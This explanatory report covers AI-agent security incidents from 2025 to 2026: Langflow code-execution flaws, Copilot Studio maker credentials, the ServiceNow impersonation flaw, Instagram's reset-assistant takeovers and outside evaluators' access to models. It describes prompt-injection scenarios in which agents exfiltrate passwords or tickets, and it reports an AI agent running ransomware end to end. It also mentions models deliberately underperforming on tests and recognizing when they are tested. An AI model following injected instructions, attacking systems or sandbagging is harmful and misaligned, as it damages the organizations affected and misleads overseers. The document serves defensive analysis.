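Attacks began on 27 June 2026, more than five months after the flaw became public. Resecurity reported over 220 attempts from 64 internet addresses before CISA added the flaw to its list on 21 July. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds DD-WRT, Langflow and WordPress flaws*, gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

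The fix Resecurity describes is better than requiring a login because it protects even a server without one, at least from attacks through this function. The function now checks whether code is valid without running it, and the developers added an automated test to catch the mistake if it returns. Resecurity says the fix came in version 1.10.1, but the list of affected versions stops at 1.7.3, so the status of the versions in between is unclear. Upgrading to 1.10.1 or later avoids this uncertainty.

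### What a sandbox isolates and what it still shares

Many services that run code for AI agents use a sandbox. A common kind is a container, which gives a program its own files and hides other running programs from it, but shares the core of the operating system with other containers. A virtual machine provides more separation by imitating a whole computer with its own operating system. Developers may use either to run code a model has written or to preview an agent before releasing it.

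A sandbox should stop code from reading other customers' files or interfering with their programs, but the people who set it up may give it access to other things the agent needs.

| What the sandbox may share | Why it is there | What hostile code could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | The agent has to download data or call other services | Find internal systems and connect to them, or send data out |
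| Cloud identity | The agent can use the company's storage and databases without a stored password | Obtain an access token for the company's cloud account |
| Environment secrets, which are passwords and keys that a program receives when it starts | The agent has to log in to models, databases and other services | Copy the secrets and use them somewhere else |

Suppose a company uses an agent to analyse its sales figures and puts the database password in the sandbox. Someone sends the company a spreadsheet with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by writing code that sends the password to a stranger. The isolation works as intended, because the code never leaves the sandbox or touches another customer's files, but it doesn't protect the password. People who build environments for evaluating AI models also have to decide what the model can access.

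In the 2026 attacks on Langflow, users' code ran alongside Langflow's own secrets. Operators often put the whole Langflow server in a container, which separates it from other programs but does not separate users' code from those secrets. According to Resecurity, the official container normally runs as root, the user with the most permissions inside it. Attackers looked for environment secrets, files with cloud passwords, and tokens from the cloud identity service, all of which they could find without breaking out of the container.

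Better isolation alone would not have prevented these thefts. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) recommended keeping cloud credentials and AI service keys out of the environment of any server that runs agents, and limiting where that server can connect. For instance, the sandbox could send its database queries to a separate program that holds the password. Hostile code could still make harmful queries through that program, but it could not copy the password and use it elsewhere. Hardy's compiler shows why that program must also check who is responsible for each query.

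### When the model writes the code

Langflow also has an assistant that uses a language model to write new blocks. Before version 1.9.0, Langflow ran the model's code on the server while checking whether it was valid. *Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation*, which Langflow's developers published on 24 March 2026, rates the flaw as critical. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* gives it a score of 9.9 and explains that an attacker needed access to the assistant and a way to influence what the model wrote.

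This was the same design mistake as in Langflow's original checking function, but in a part of the product where the user might only have told an assistant what block they wanted, without writing any code.

The flaw's high score is debatable. By Sunkavally's reasoning, someone with an account could already run code, so they would gain little by tricking the assistant into running it. But Langflow has a setting that controls whether users may add their own code, and an attacker could gain much more from the trick on a server that forbids custom code.

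The reasoning also assumes that the attacker is the person using the assistant. If a user with an account pastes in a document containing a prompt injection, the document's author may influence the code the model writes without having an account. Neither advisory describes such an attack, but the possibility shows why a user's permission to run code is not enough to justify running whatever a model writes during that user's session.

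### Which flaws attackers used

| Flaw | Fix | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | Version 0.14.1 | None recorded by mid-2025 |
| Custom GPT test function | OpenAI patched its servers | None reported |
| Langflow code check, CVE-2025-3248 | Version 1.3.0 | On CISA's list from May 2025 |
| Langflow code check, CVE-2026-0770 | Version 1.10.1 | On CISA's list from July 2026 |
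| Langflow assistant, CVE-2026-33873 | Version 1.9.0 | None reported |

By August 2026, CISA's list included at least five Langflow flaws. Resecurity's account covers two of the others, one of them in a function for building agents that their owners have made public. A fifth, CVE-2026-9198, let people without a login run code by combining several of Langflow's functions, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

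How people run each product probably explains much of the difference. A Langflow server may be reachable from the internet all day, so attackers can scan for it, whereas a developer may run the Inspector on a laptop only during testing. OpenAI could protect every custom GPT by updating its own servers, but Langflow's developers had to wait for each operator to install the new version, and some took a long time.

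In July 2026, fifteen months after version 1.3.0 came out, Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig reported an attack that began with CVE-2025-3248. An AI agent used the vulnerability to enter a Langflow server, then searched for keys to AI services, cloud credentials and database passwords. It also copied Langflow's database and found a storage system on the internal network that still used its default password. The agent later attacked a separate production database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration settings and left a ransom demand. It never saved the encryption key, so paying would not have recovered the data.

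Clark called this the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent's code contained explanations of its choices, and after one failed login the agent produced a working correction in 31 seconds. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code and responded to errors. The evidence that it worked without human help is weaker, because Sysdig does not know how the agent got the administrator's password for the database server, and a person may have supplied it.

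Clark also mentions text planted for the agent to read and a stolen file that remained "inside the jail". The Langflow server may therefore have been a decoy Sysdig used to observe attackers. Clark describes the database server as the victim's production system.

### Did AI make a difference?

AI made little difference to how most of these flaws worked. Exploiting the first Langflow flaw, the Inspector flaw or the custom GPT flaw did not require misleading a language model. CISA classifies the first Langflow flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, the same category given in the Inspector's entry. Christopher Jess of the software security company Black Duck told SecurityWeek that the custom GPT flaw was a "textbook example" of server-side request forgery, which OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has included in its list of the ten main web risks since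 2021.

The protections were also familiar. The Inspector could have used a session token like Jupyter's from the start, and Langflow already had a login that the checking function did not use. Lumelsky thought that tools for MCP were still in their infancy, which may be why their developers had not yet added such protections. But that explanation would also apply to other new software, and none of these reports compares the number of flaws in agent tools with the number in other new products.

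AI had more effect on what an attacker could gain. A server for building agents may hold keys to several AI services, databases and cloud accounts because its agents need them, so a missing login on the server can expose many other systems. Clark added that people often set up such servers quickly and without network protections.

The assistant flaw differs from the others because a model generated the dangerous code. For the other flaws, a developer could add a check on the address, the login or the source of the request. A login check on the assistant can identify the user, but not whether the user or the author of some document led the model to write a particular line of code.

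## AI agents that run on someone else's permissions, 2025 to 2026

Identifying an agent's user gives little protection if the agent then acts with someone else's login. This can happen in Microsoft Copilot Studio, which lets office workers build AI agents with little or no programming. The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can connect it to other services with their own stored logins, known as maker credentials. After the maker publishes the agent, its users reach those services with the maker's permissions instead of their own.

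### How a help-desk agent shares its maker's access

Leila works on a company's IT help desk and builds an agent that answers questions about support tickets. She connects it to the ticket database with her own login. It answers a few test questions correctly, so she publishes it to the whole company.

Omar, who works in the warehouse, has no access to the ticket database. He asks the agent when his laptop will be ready, and the agent tells him. He then asks why a colleague can't log in, and the agent summarizes a ticket that mentions a disciplinary investigation. The database released the ticket because the agent runs on Leila's permissions, so it checked hers instead of Omar's. Her tests could not have revealed the problem, because she is allowed to read every ticket.

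Leila could have chosen end-user credentials, which make each user sign in to the connected service. The table compares the two settings.

| | Maker credentials | End-user credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs in to the database? | Leila, when she builds the agent | Omar, when he asks a question that needs it |
| Which tickets can Omar see? | Any that Leila can read | Only those he can read himself |
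| Whose name does the database log? | Leila's | Omar's |
| Can the agent work when nobody is using it? | Yes | No |

End-user credentials would have kept the colleague's ticket private, but Omar could not have asked about his laptop either, because he has no account in the database. Microsoft suggests using the maker's login for low-risk tasks, such as fetching a weather forecast or looking up the support team's phone number by postal code. It recommends the user's login for data that only certain people may see. Leila's agent handles both kinds of question with one login. An account that could read only repair dates would have been safer.

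Maker credentials also make misuse harder to trace. Obsidian Security's *Maker Mode Security* (2026) points out that the connected service logs the maker, while Copilot Studio logs the person using the agent, and neither platform links the two records. Leila's database would show that she had read the ticket, just as the shop's log named only Priya. Obsidian also warns that an agent can keep using a maker's credentials after the maker leaves and the company disables their account. This probably depends on how soon each connected service stops accepting the stored login.

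### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

In February 2026, Microsoft listed ten common mistakes it had seen in organizations' agents. Its main example is a help-desk agent much like Leila's. A support worker connects the agent to an internal database through MCP and decides that users don't need to log in, since the agent is only for employees. Microsoft counted more than half of the ten mistakes in this agent.

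| Misconfiguration | Main controls Microsoft recommends |
|---|---|
| Sharing an agent with the whole organization | Limit how widely makers can share |
| Letting people use an agent without logging in | Require a login across the organization |
| Sending web requests directly instead of through Microsoft's managed connections | Restrict direct requests, especially in published agents |
| Letting an agent email outsiders or choose its own recipients | Restrict email actions and monitor agents as they run |
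| Leaving unused agents and connections in place | Review the inventory and retire them |
| Using maker credentials | Restrict them and warn makers who select them |
| Writing passwords or keys into an agent | Keep them in a separate secret store |
| Leaving MCP tools active without review | Allow only approved tools |
| Giving an agent no instructions | Train makers and filter for prompt injection |
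| Keeping agents whose owners have left | Find them and quarantine them |

Microsoft traced several of these mistakes to testing. Makers turn off the login requirement to try an agent out, use their own credentials for convenience during development, or paste in a key while debugging. They then publish the agent without undoing the change. Copilot Studio warns makers about some of these settings before publication, but they can publish anyway.

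Some of the settings are fairly safe on their own. If Leila shared her agent only with help-desk colleagues who can already read the same tickets, running it on her credentials would give them no new access. The danger comes from combining her credentials with company-wide sharing, which she could easily miss if she makes the two decisions weeks apart.

An attacker may not need to use the agent. Suppose Leila also lets it send email. Someone could submit a ticket containing a prompt injection to make the agent send other tickets to an outside address. End-user credentials would limit the theft to tickets that the current user can read, but they would not stop the agent from following the injected instruction. Microsoft therefore recommends restricting email and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

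Microsoft's list is evidence that these mistakes occur in real organizations, but it does not show which are most common, because Microsoft did not publish how often it found each one.

### The disagreement over defaults

Microsoft and some security companies disagree about which credentials an agent uses by default. Microsoft states in its documentation that end-user credentials are the default for connectors and flows, the usual ways of linking an agent to another service. If the agent's maker switches to their own credentials, a security scan warns them before they publish.

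Obsidian says that maker credentials are the default. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at BeyondTrust, said the same in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*. He added that the protective controls are all optional, so organizations without them often don't realize how much access their agents have.

Both sides have commercial reasons to present the product as they do. Microsoft sells Copilot Studio, and Obsidian's article ends by advertising a product that finds agents with maker credentials. But Microsoft's own publications contain some support for the security companies:

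- In its February list, Microsoft wrote that makers might use their own credentials because this is "the default setting of certain tools". It did not name the tools.
- Some agents start automatically when something happens, such as the arrival of a new file. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, these triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and users may be able to reach data with them.
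- Microsoft lets makers choose either kind of credential unless an administrator intervenes.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what "default" means. It can mean the option already selected when a maker adds a tool, or the options an organization allows before its administrators change anything. For ordinary connectors, Microsoft's documentation is the better evidence for the first meaning because it describes the setting specifically. Maxwell-Stewart is right about the second, since makers can share their own access unless their organization prevents it. The selected option may also have changed over time, which would explain part of the conflict, but neither security company dates its observation.

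None of this establishes how many published agents use maker credentials. Obsidian claims that 90% of agents in business software have excessive permissions, but does not explain how it measured this, and an agent can have excessive permissions without using its maker's login. An organization can check its own agents with a Microsoft search that finds published agents with maker credentials.

Administrators had to wait for the general release of a control that blocks these credentials. An early notice to customers, reposted by the IT company itelio, gave 30 October 2025 as the start of general availability. A later notice, also on itelio's site, gave 25 August 2026. Microsoft (2026) listed September 2025 as the start of the preview, so some organizations may have had the control much earlier.

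The control that blocks maker credentials is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, every tool in the affected part of the organization immediately requires the user's login. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because nobody is present to sign in. These failures give organizations a reason to leave the control off, and Microsoft faced the same difficulty with its own services in Entra ID.

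Microsoft (2026) also planned a narrower control for September 2026, which would stop makers from sharing agents that run on the makers' own credentials. Leila could then have built and tested her agent with her own login, but not shared it with Omar. This seems a better default than blocking the credentials completely, because it allows testing but prevents the sharing that exposes the data. It would still need an exception for background agents that many people have to use.

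### Previewing an agent as a chosen user

Leila would have found her mistake if she had tested the agent as Omar. Several platforms now offer role simulation for this purpose, but they differ in whose access the test uses and whether the agent's actions are real.

Copilot Studio lets makers run a set of test questions with a chosen account. Microsoft's *Change the details of a test set* gives the example of a director and an intern, who get different answers from the same agent because they can open different documents. The maker has to sign in to an account to add it, and the agent then uses that account's credentials during the test. This tests permissions realistically, but the results can include sensitive information that the director's account retrieved. A maker who has only an intern's permissions but can open the results could read that information, much as anyone who opened one of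 Okta's support files could read the credentials inside.

Insider One, a marketing software company, lets client businesses preview a shopping or support agent as one of their own customers. The tester looks the customer up by email address, phone number or another identifier, and the agent loads that person's real profile. Insider One's *Preview Your AI Agent as a Specific User* warns that the preview "is not a dry run". If the agent can cancel orders, a test request can cancel a real order.

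The tester needs permission to view personal data and must tick a box confirming that the customer has consented. Insider One recommends using a made-up profile for everyday tests, as Canvas does with its Test Student. Insider One says on the same page that a preview sends the customer no messages, but it also lists notifications among the real actions an agent might trigger. The first statement probably means that the customer does not see the test chat, but a tester could easily read it as a promise that nothing will reach the customer.

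Intercom introduced a similar preview for its customer-service agent, Fin, in July 2025. Intercom's *Preview how Fin responds to a real user* (2025) describes it as a way to "impersonate real users" with live or dummy data. Fin's help page also describes a preview for a whole group of customers, such as those on a particular plan, in which automated actions do not run. That is safer for checking what the agent writes, but it cannot be used to test whether an action would work.

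Workato, a company that connects business applications, takes almost the opposite approach to Microsoft. According to Workato's *Agent Studio Test mode*, a test uses the connection the builder has set up, even for functions that will use each user's own access after release. The functions also run on live systems, according to another Workato page. If Leila tested her agent this way, she could change real tickets without learning anything about what Omar would be able to see.

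Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, simulates actions by default when a developer previews an agent. According to Salesforce's *agent preview*, the language model uses the agent's description to infer what an action might have returned. A simulated action cannot cancel a real order, and it cannot show that a user lacks permission for the action, because no service checks the user's permissions. Live mode runs the real code in the developer's own test area of the platform.

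No publicly reported incident appears to involve an attacker exploiting one of these previews. This is weak evidence that they are safe, since some are new and accidents may be hard to recognize. A real order cancelled during a test looks like any other cancelled order unless the platform records who ran the test. The flaw in Facebook's View As also existed for more than a year before Facebook found it.

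Older impersonation features can also expose new kinds of data once a product includes an AI assistant. Ardoq, whose software maps companies' IT systems, lets administrators impersonate users but blocks its AI assistant during impersonation. The assistant keeps a history of each person's conversations, and the company thought showing it to an administrator would violate the user's privacy. Ardoq accepted that the block made impersonation less useful for testing and hoped to add chats that leave no history.

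### The ServiceNow flaw

In October 2025, a security researcher showed that an outsider could use a person's email address to impersonate any user of some ServiceNow systems. ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to handle IT requests, staff questions and similar work. The software includes a chatbot, which employees can also reach from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

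When a message arrives from another program, ServiceNow has to check that the program is genuine and work out which employee sent the message. ServiceNow had added new connections so that other companies' AI agents could communicate with its own. Aaron Costello of AppOmni found that both checks were weak on these connections:

- Every customer's system used the same secret to identify a genuine program. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer with the connections turned on.
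- After receiving the secret, ServiceNow linked the sender to an employee's account using only an email address. It did not ask for a password or a second login step.

By themselves, these weaknesses let an attacker send a message as someone else, perhaps to deceive a support worker, but not see the reply. AI agents made the impersonation much more powerful. ServiceNow supplied customers with a sample agent that could create records in any database table, including those that store user accounts and administrator rights. In Costello's test, an outsider posing as an administrator had the agent create an account and give it administrator rights. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in.

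The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the person giving the instructions, and Costello could confirm without seeing the question. Requiring a second person's approval, as the New York regulator had suggested for Twitter's support tools, might have stopped the attack.

The agent also did not need to be available in any chat program. It could run as long as it was active and the impersonated user had the necessary permissions. A sample agent that nobody had ever used might therefore have exposed a customer. This is one reason AppOmni and Microsoft advise organizations to turn off dormant agents.

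AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and by 30 October ServiceNow had fixed the systems it hosted. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. According to AppOmni's timeline, ServiceNow emailed customers on 30 October, while *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (Underhill, 2026) dates the broader notice to January. The flaw entered the public vulnerability record as CVE-2025-12420 on 12 January 2026.

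GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from ServiceNow and 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which used an older version of the scale. CISA's January assessment lists no exploitation, and Underhill reports that ServiceNow had not seen any by the time it published its notice. An attacker's changes would probably have appeared under the impersonated person's name, so investigators could have mistaken them for ordinary work.

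ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the sample agent. AppOmni objected that these changes fixed only one instance of the problem, because customers can build equally powerful agents and configure connections in the same way. It recommended a second login step whenever a system links an outside identity to an employee's account. This step would have blocked Costello's attack before it reached an agent, and would also help if someone stole a properly protected secret.

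AppOmni has a commercial interest in the flaw. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) describes the company as a provider of security for online business applications, and AppOmni used its account of the flaw to promote a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents. ServiceNow's public record supports the main finding, that an outsider could impersonate another user and do whatever that user could do. AppOmni's claim that this was the most severe AI-related vulnerability yet found is harder to assess, because the company did not compare the flaw with others.

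### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could help people with account problems. That spring, attackers exploited it by asking for help with accounts they did not own.

When someone forgets a password, a website usually sends a reset link to the email address already on the account. Only the owner should be able to read messages there, so access to that inbox serves as proof of identity. Meta's assistant could request such a link for a user. According to a Meta statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the system did not properly check that the address supplied in the chat matched the one on the account. It therefore sent reset links to the hackers.

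The hackers took over several well-known accounts, including those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics company Sephora, and John Bentivegna, a senior member of the US Space Force. They reportedly sold some of the accounts. Someone who got into an account could have read its direct messages and seen the owner's contact details and date of birth, though Meta did not know whether this had happened.

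Meta filed a breach notice in the US state of Maine in June. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports from the filing that the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. The widely reported figure of more than 20,000 accounts is therefore Meta's own estimate, but the number of thefts may be lower. Meta counted people whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication (a second login step), and whose accounts someone probably entered after the reset. Amber Hannah, a lawyer for Meta, acknowledged that some of the people who entered the accounts may have been the rightful owners, SecurityWeek reported.

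Other accounts of the attack differ in some details. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, summarizes the original report by the news site 404 Media, which found messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months. He also writes that hackers could complete two-factor authentication after changing an account's email address, but Meta says that accounts with two-factor authentication were safe. The reports may be using "two-factor authentication" to mean the code that the assistant emailed, which would not be a second step if the hacker had chosen the address.

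Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links and made affected users reset their passwords. It also removed the code that had allowed the assistant to reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots for the same problem, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

### Did the assistant make a mistake?

Meta stated that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the system. This explanation is plausible, though it could sound like an attempt to protect the reputation of a new AI product. Nobody needed to mislead the language model into ignoring its instructions, and if the reset system accepted any email address, an ordinary web form connected to it would have had the same flaw.

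Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* accepts most of this explanation but argues that the AI system still mattered. A human support worker might have questioned a stranger's request to change the recovery address of a celebrity's account, and refused it. On this view, companies have long relied on employees to notice suspicious requests instead of building those checks into their software. When an AI assistant takes over the job, those checks are lost and nothing else in the system replaces them.

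Replacing staff with software carries a real risk, but human workers are less reliable than the argument implies. Attackers took over Barack Obama's Twitter account in 2020 by deceiving the employees who were supposed to notice something wrong. Judgment also varies between workers, so an attacker who fails with one can try another. Sending reset links only to an address already on the account would have protected Instagram's users whether a person or a model handled the request. It would not help owners who have lost access to their old email address, and they are often the people who most need support.

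AI probably mattered more to the speed of the attack. A chatbot can handle many requests at once, and Meta took about six weeks to discover the breach. Stack Overflow suggests that better monitoring would have revealed the same unusual action on thousands of unrelated accounts. That seems likely, though Meta has not published how the requests were spread over those weeks.

### Which cases were confused deputies

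| Case | Main failure | Role of a diagnostic or impersonation feature |
|---|---|---|
| Maker credentials | Confused deputy | Indirect, because makers often leave the credentials in place after testing |
| ServiceNow | Failed authentication | None |
| Instagram | Confused deputy, caused by failed authentication | None |

Leila's agent meets Gallo's definition of a confused deputy. Omar cannot read his colleague's ticket, but the agent can, and it reads the ticket for him because he asks. He is probably entitled to the answer about his own laptop, since Leila built the agent to answer questions like that. But the agent uses the same login for both questions, and the database has no record of which tickets Leila meant to share. The case closely resembles Hardy's compiler, because each login and permission works as its designers intended.

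ServiceNow's system had already accepted the attacker as an administrator, so its agent did what an administrator was allowed to do and did not confuse two people's authority in this way. Twitter's support tool similarly worked for attackers who had employees' logins. Like Microsoft's Actor tokens, the ServiceNow flaw let software name a user without proof that the user had asked for anything. ServiceNow classified it as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That describes the sample agent well, but taking away the agent's powers would have left outsiders able to send messages as any employee.

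In the Instagram attack, the hackers asked for a reset link and chose the account and the destination, and Meta's system used its own authority to send the link. They did not have to pose as an employee or use a stolen login. Meta's system was a confused deputy, like the custom GPT test function, which sent requests wherever the user chose. But the missing comparison between email addresses was also how Meta was supposed to authenticate the account's owner, so checking who was responsible for each tool call would have stopped the attack only if Meta had another reliable way to identify that person.

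None of these cases required an attacker to use a diagnostic or impersonation feature. ServiceNow's *Impersonating users* describes a feature that lets administrators see the platform as another user and records their actions as that user's, but Costello's attack did not use it. ServiceNow's *Test user access to an agentic workflow* describes a test that checks whether only the intended people can start an automated process involving AI agents. The test can find overly broad permissions, but it would probably have missed the flaw Costello exploited, because the system would have treated the attacker as one of the intended people.

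## Access given to outside evaluators of AI models, 2024 to 2026

AI developers also give outsiders access so that they can test a model or check the developer's claims about its safety. Anyone with an ordinary account can see how a released model answers questions. An evaluator needs access normally reserved for the company's staff to learn why the model gives those answers, or how the company uses it before release. That access could expose the company's most valuable secrets if stolen or misused.

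### What evaluators ask for

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into the levels below. The weights in the table are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the model and read its outputs | A harmful answer to a particular question |
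| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as how likely each possible next word was | Small changes to a question that bring a harmful answer closer |
| White-box | See everything inside the model, including its weights, and train it further | An ability that the developer tried to remove but that returns after a little more training |
| Outside-the-box | Read the developer's code, training data, documentation and test results | Shortcuts in development, or risks that the developer's own tests missed |

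Outside-the-box access covers the company's work rather than the model, so an evaluator could have it without being able to use the model.

Companies have often given evaluators more than the ability to query a model but less than full white-box access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes tests on early versions of models before release. Some testers tried models without their safety measures, which shows what a model could do if someone got past those measures. Others could read the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. This text can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which testers might miss from the answers alone.

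METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has also examined models that companies were using internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought.

### The 2024 argument against relying on queries

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the publicly known outside audits of the leading private models had consisted mainly of queries. They argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. A model can receive too many inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but they can't rule one out with any finite number of queries. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying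 problem.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics can query it in many conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence than queries alone that the model will not pander in other conversations. But Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the tools for reading a model's internal state were imperfect, so their argument for white-box access rested partly on what auditors might learn to do with it later.

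*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of queries than Casper and colleagues do. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Auditors can also use the same methods on models of any design. The disagreement between the two papers is limited, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than queries, and Casper and colleagues wanted deeper access mainly where the public needs closer scrutiny.

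The main objection to deeper access is that a model or a trade secret could leak. Casper and colleagues answered it with three kinds of safeguard:

- Auditors could send their analyses to the developer's servers, which would run them on the model and return only the results. The auditors could then study the weights indirectly but not copy them.
- Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in a similar way.
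- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

A server that runs auditors' analyses would be a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it acts on the auditors' requests and can read the whole model, which they cannot. Casper and colleagues noted that some results could allow an auditor to reconstruct the model's weights. Someone would therefore have to decide which requests to refuse, and researchers had not yet worked out how to make such a system both flexible and secure.

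They were also unsure whether, without new laws, companies could hold visiting auditors to security rules as firmly as employees. But they thought employees might pose the greater risk of taking knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

### Why evaluators now want to work inside the companies

By 2026, evaluators were asking for access to AI companies as well as their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour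 in tests a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. However, the point about procedures doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because questioning a model can't show whether anyone at the company reads its monitoring alerts.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

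### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine the unpublished information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

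A month later, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling them, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

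The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's earlier testing. The publication terms in the last column come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto in METR's work there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described the equipment and the redactions for that work.

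| | OpenAI's testing, 2025 | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI's pilot, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Various outside testers | Six METR staff | Staff of four organizations |
| What they can use | Models and selected test results, with deeper access if a test requires it | Access like an employee's, including internal tools | Whatever falls within each project's agreed scope |
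| Where they work | Not stated | Anthropic's workspace, on its equipment | A secure environment at OpenAI |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI reviews and approves publications | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot block a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Other stated conditions | Confidentiality agreements and strict security for sensitive access | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially | Disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods |

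Evaluators have therefore gained broader rights to publish since 2025, but companies can still redact a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know that evidence is missing, although they cannot check it. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

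NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared to give evaluators much more restricted access than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said he would grant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought it might still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

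OpenAI's narrower scope follows the security principle of least privilege, because Transluce is reviewing a particular set of tests and does not need access to the rest of the company. But an evaluator looking for unnoticed problems needs broader access because it cannot list the necessary files in advance. Crash recorders need broad access for the same reason.

### When someone steals an evaluator's access

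An evaluator that works for several AI companies is an attractive target because it may have access to unreleased models from all of them. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes the organization's precautions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can use it or read its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to it by an animal codename. Most services accept logins only from approved devices. METR's systems also check authorization for each request to a model, so access to the internal network alone is not enough to use one.

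In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that should have required a Google login. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent to reveal the key it used to access AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) reported the incident in August.

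METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use models heavily and often produce misleading error messages. It was also not paying for the credits and could not set a spending limit on the key. Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on using its credentials on personal servers, began reviewing apps before researchers put them online, and added spending alerts where it could.

The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. Because METR kept sensitive work separate, the theft was limited to money. If the same mistake had involved a key for an unreleased model without safeguards, the attacker could have used that model for three weeks.

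In May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, attempted to deceive staff, and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws. At the time, METR's transcript viewer, a public page for reading records of what AI agents did in tests, had a bug that made it possible to read unpublished results too. Those results should have come only from less sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive data.

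An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had also probed the page, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. METR had taken the page offline early in the attack and then restored it without noticing the bug. It now runs public pages on systems separate from its internal ones, so that a mistake in one cannot expose the other.

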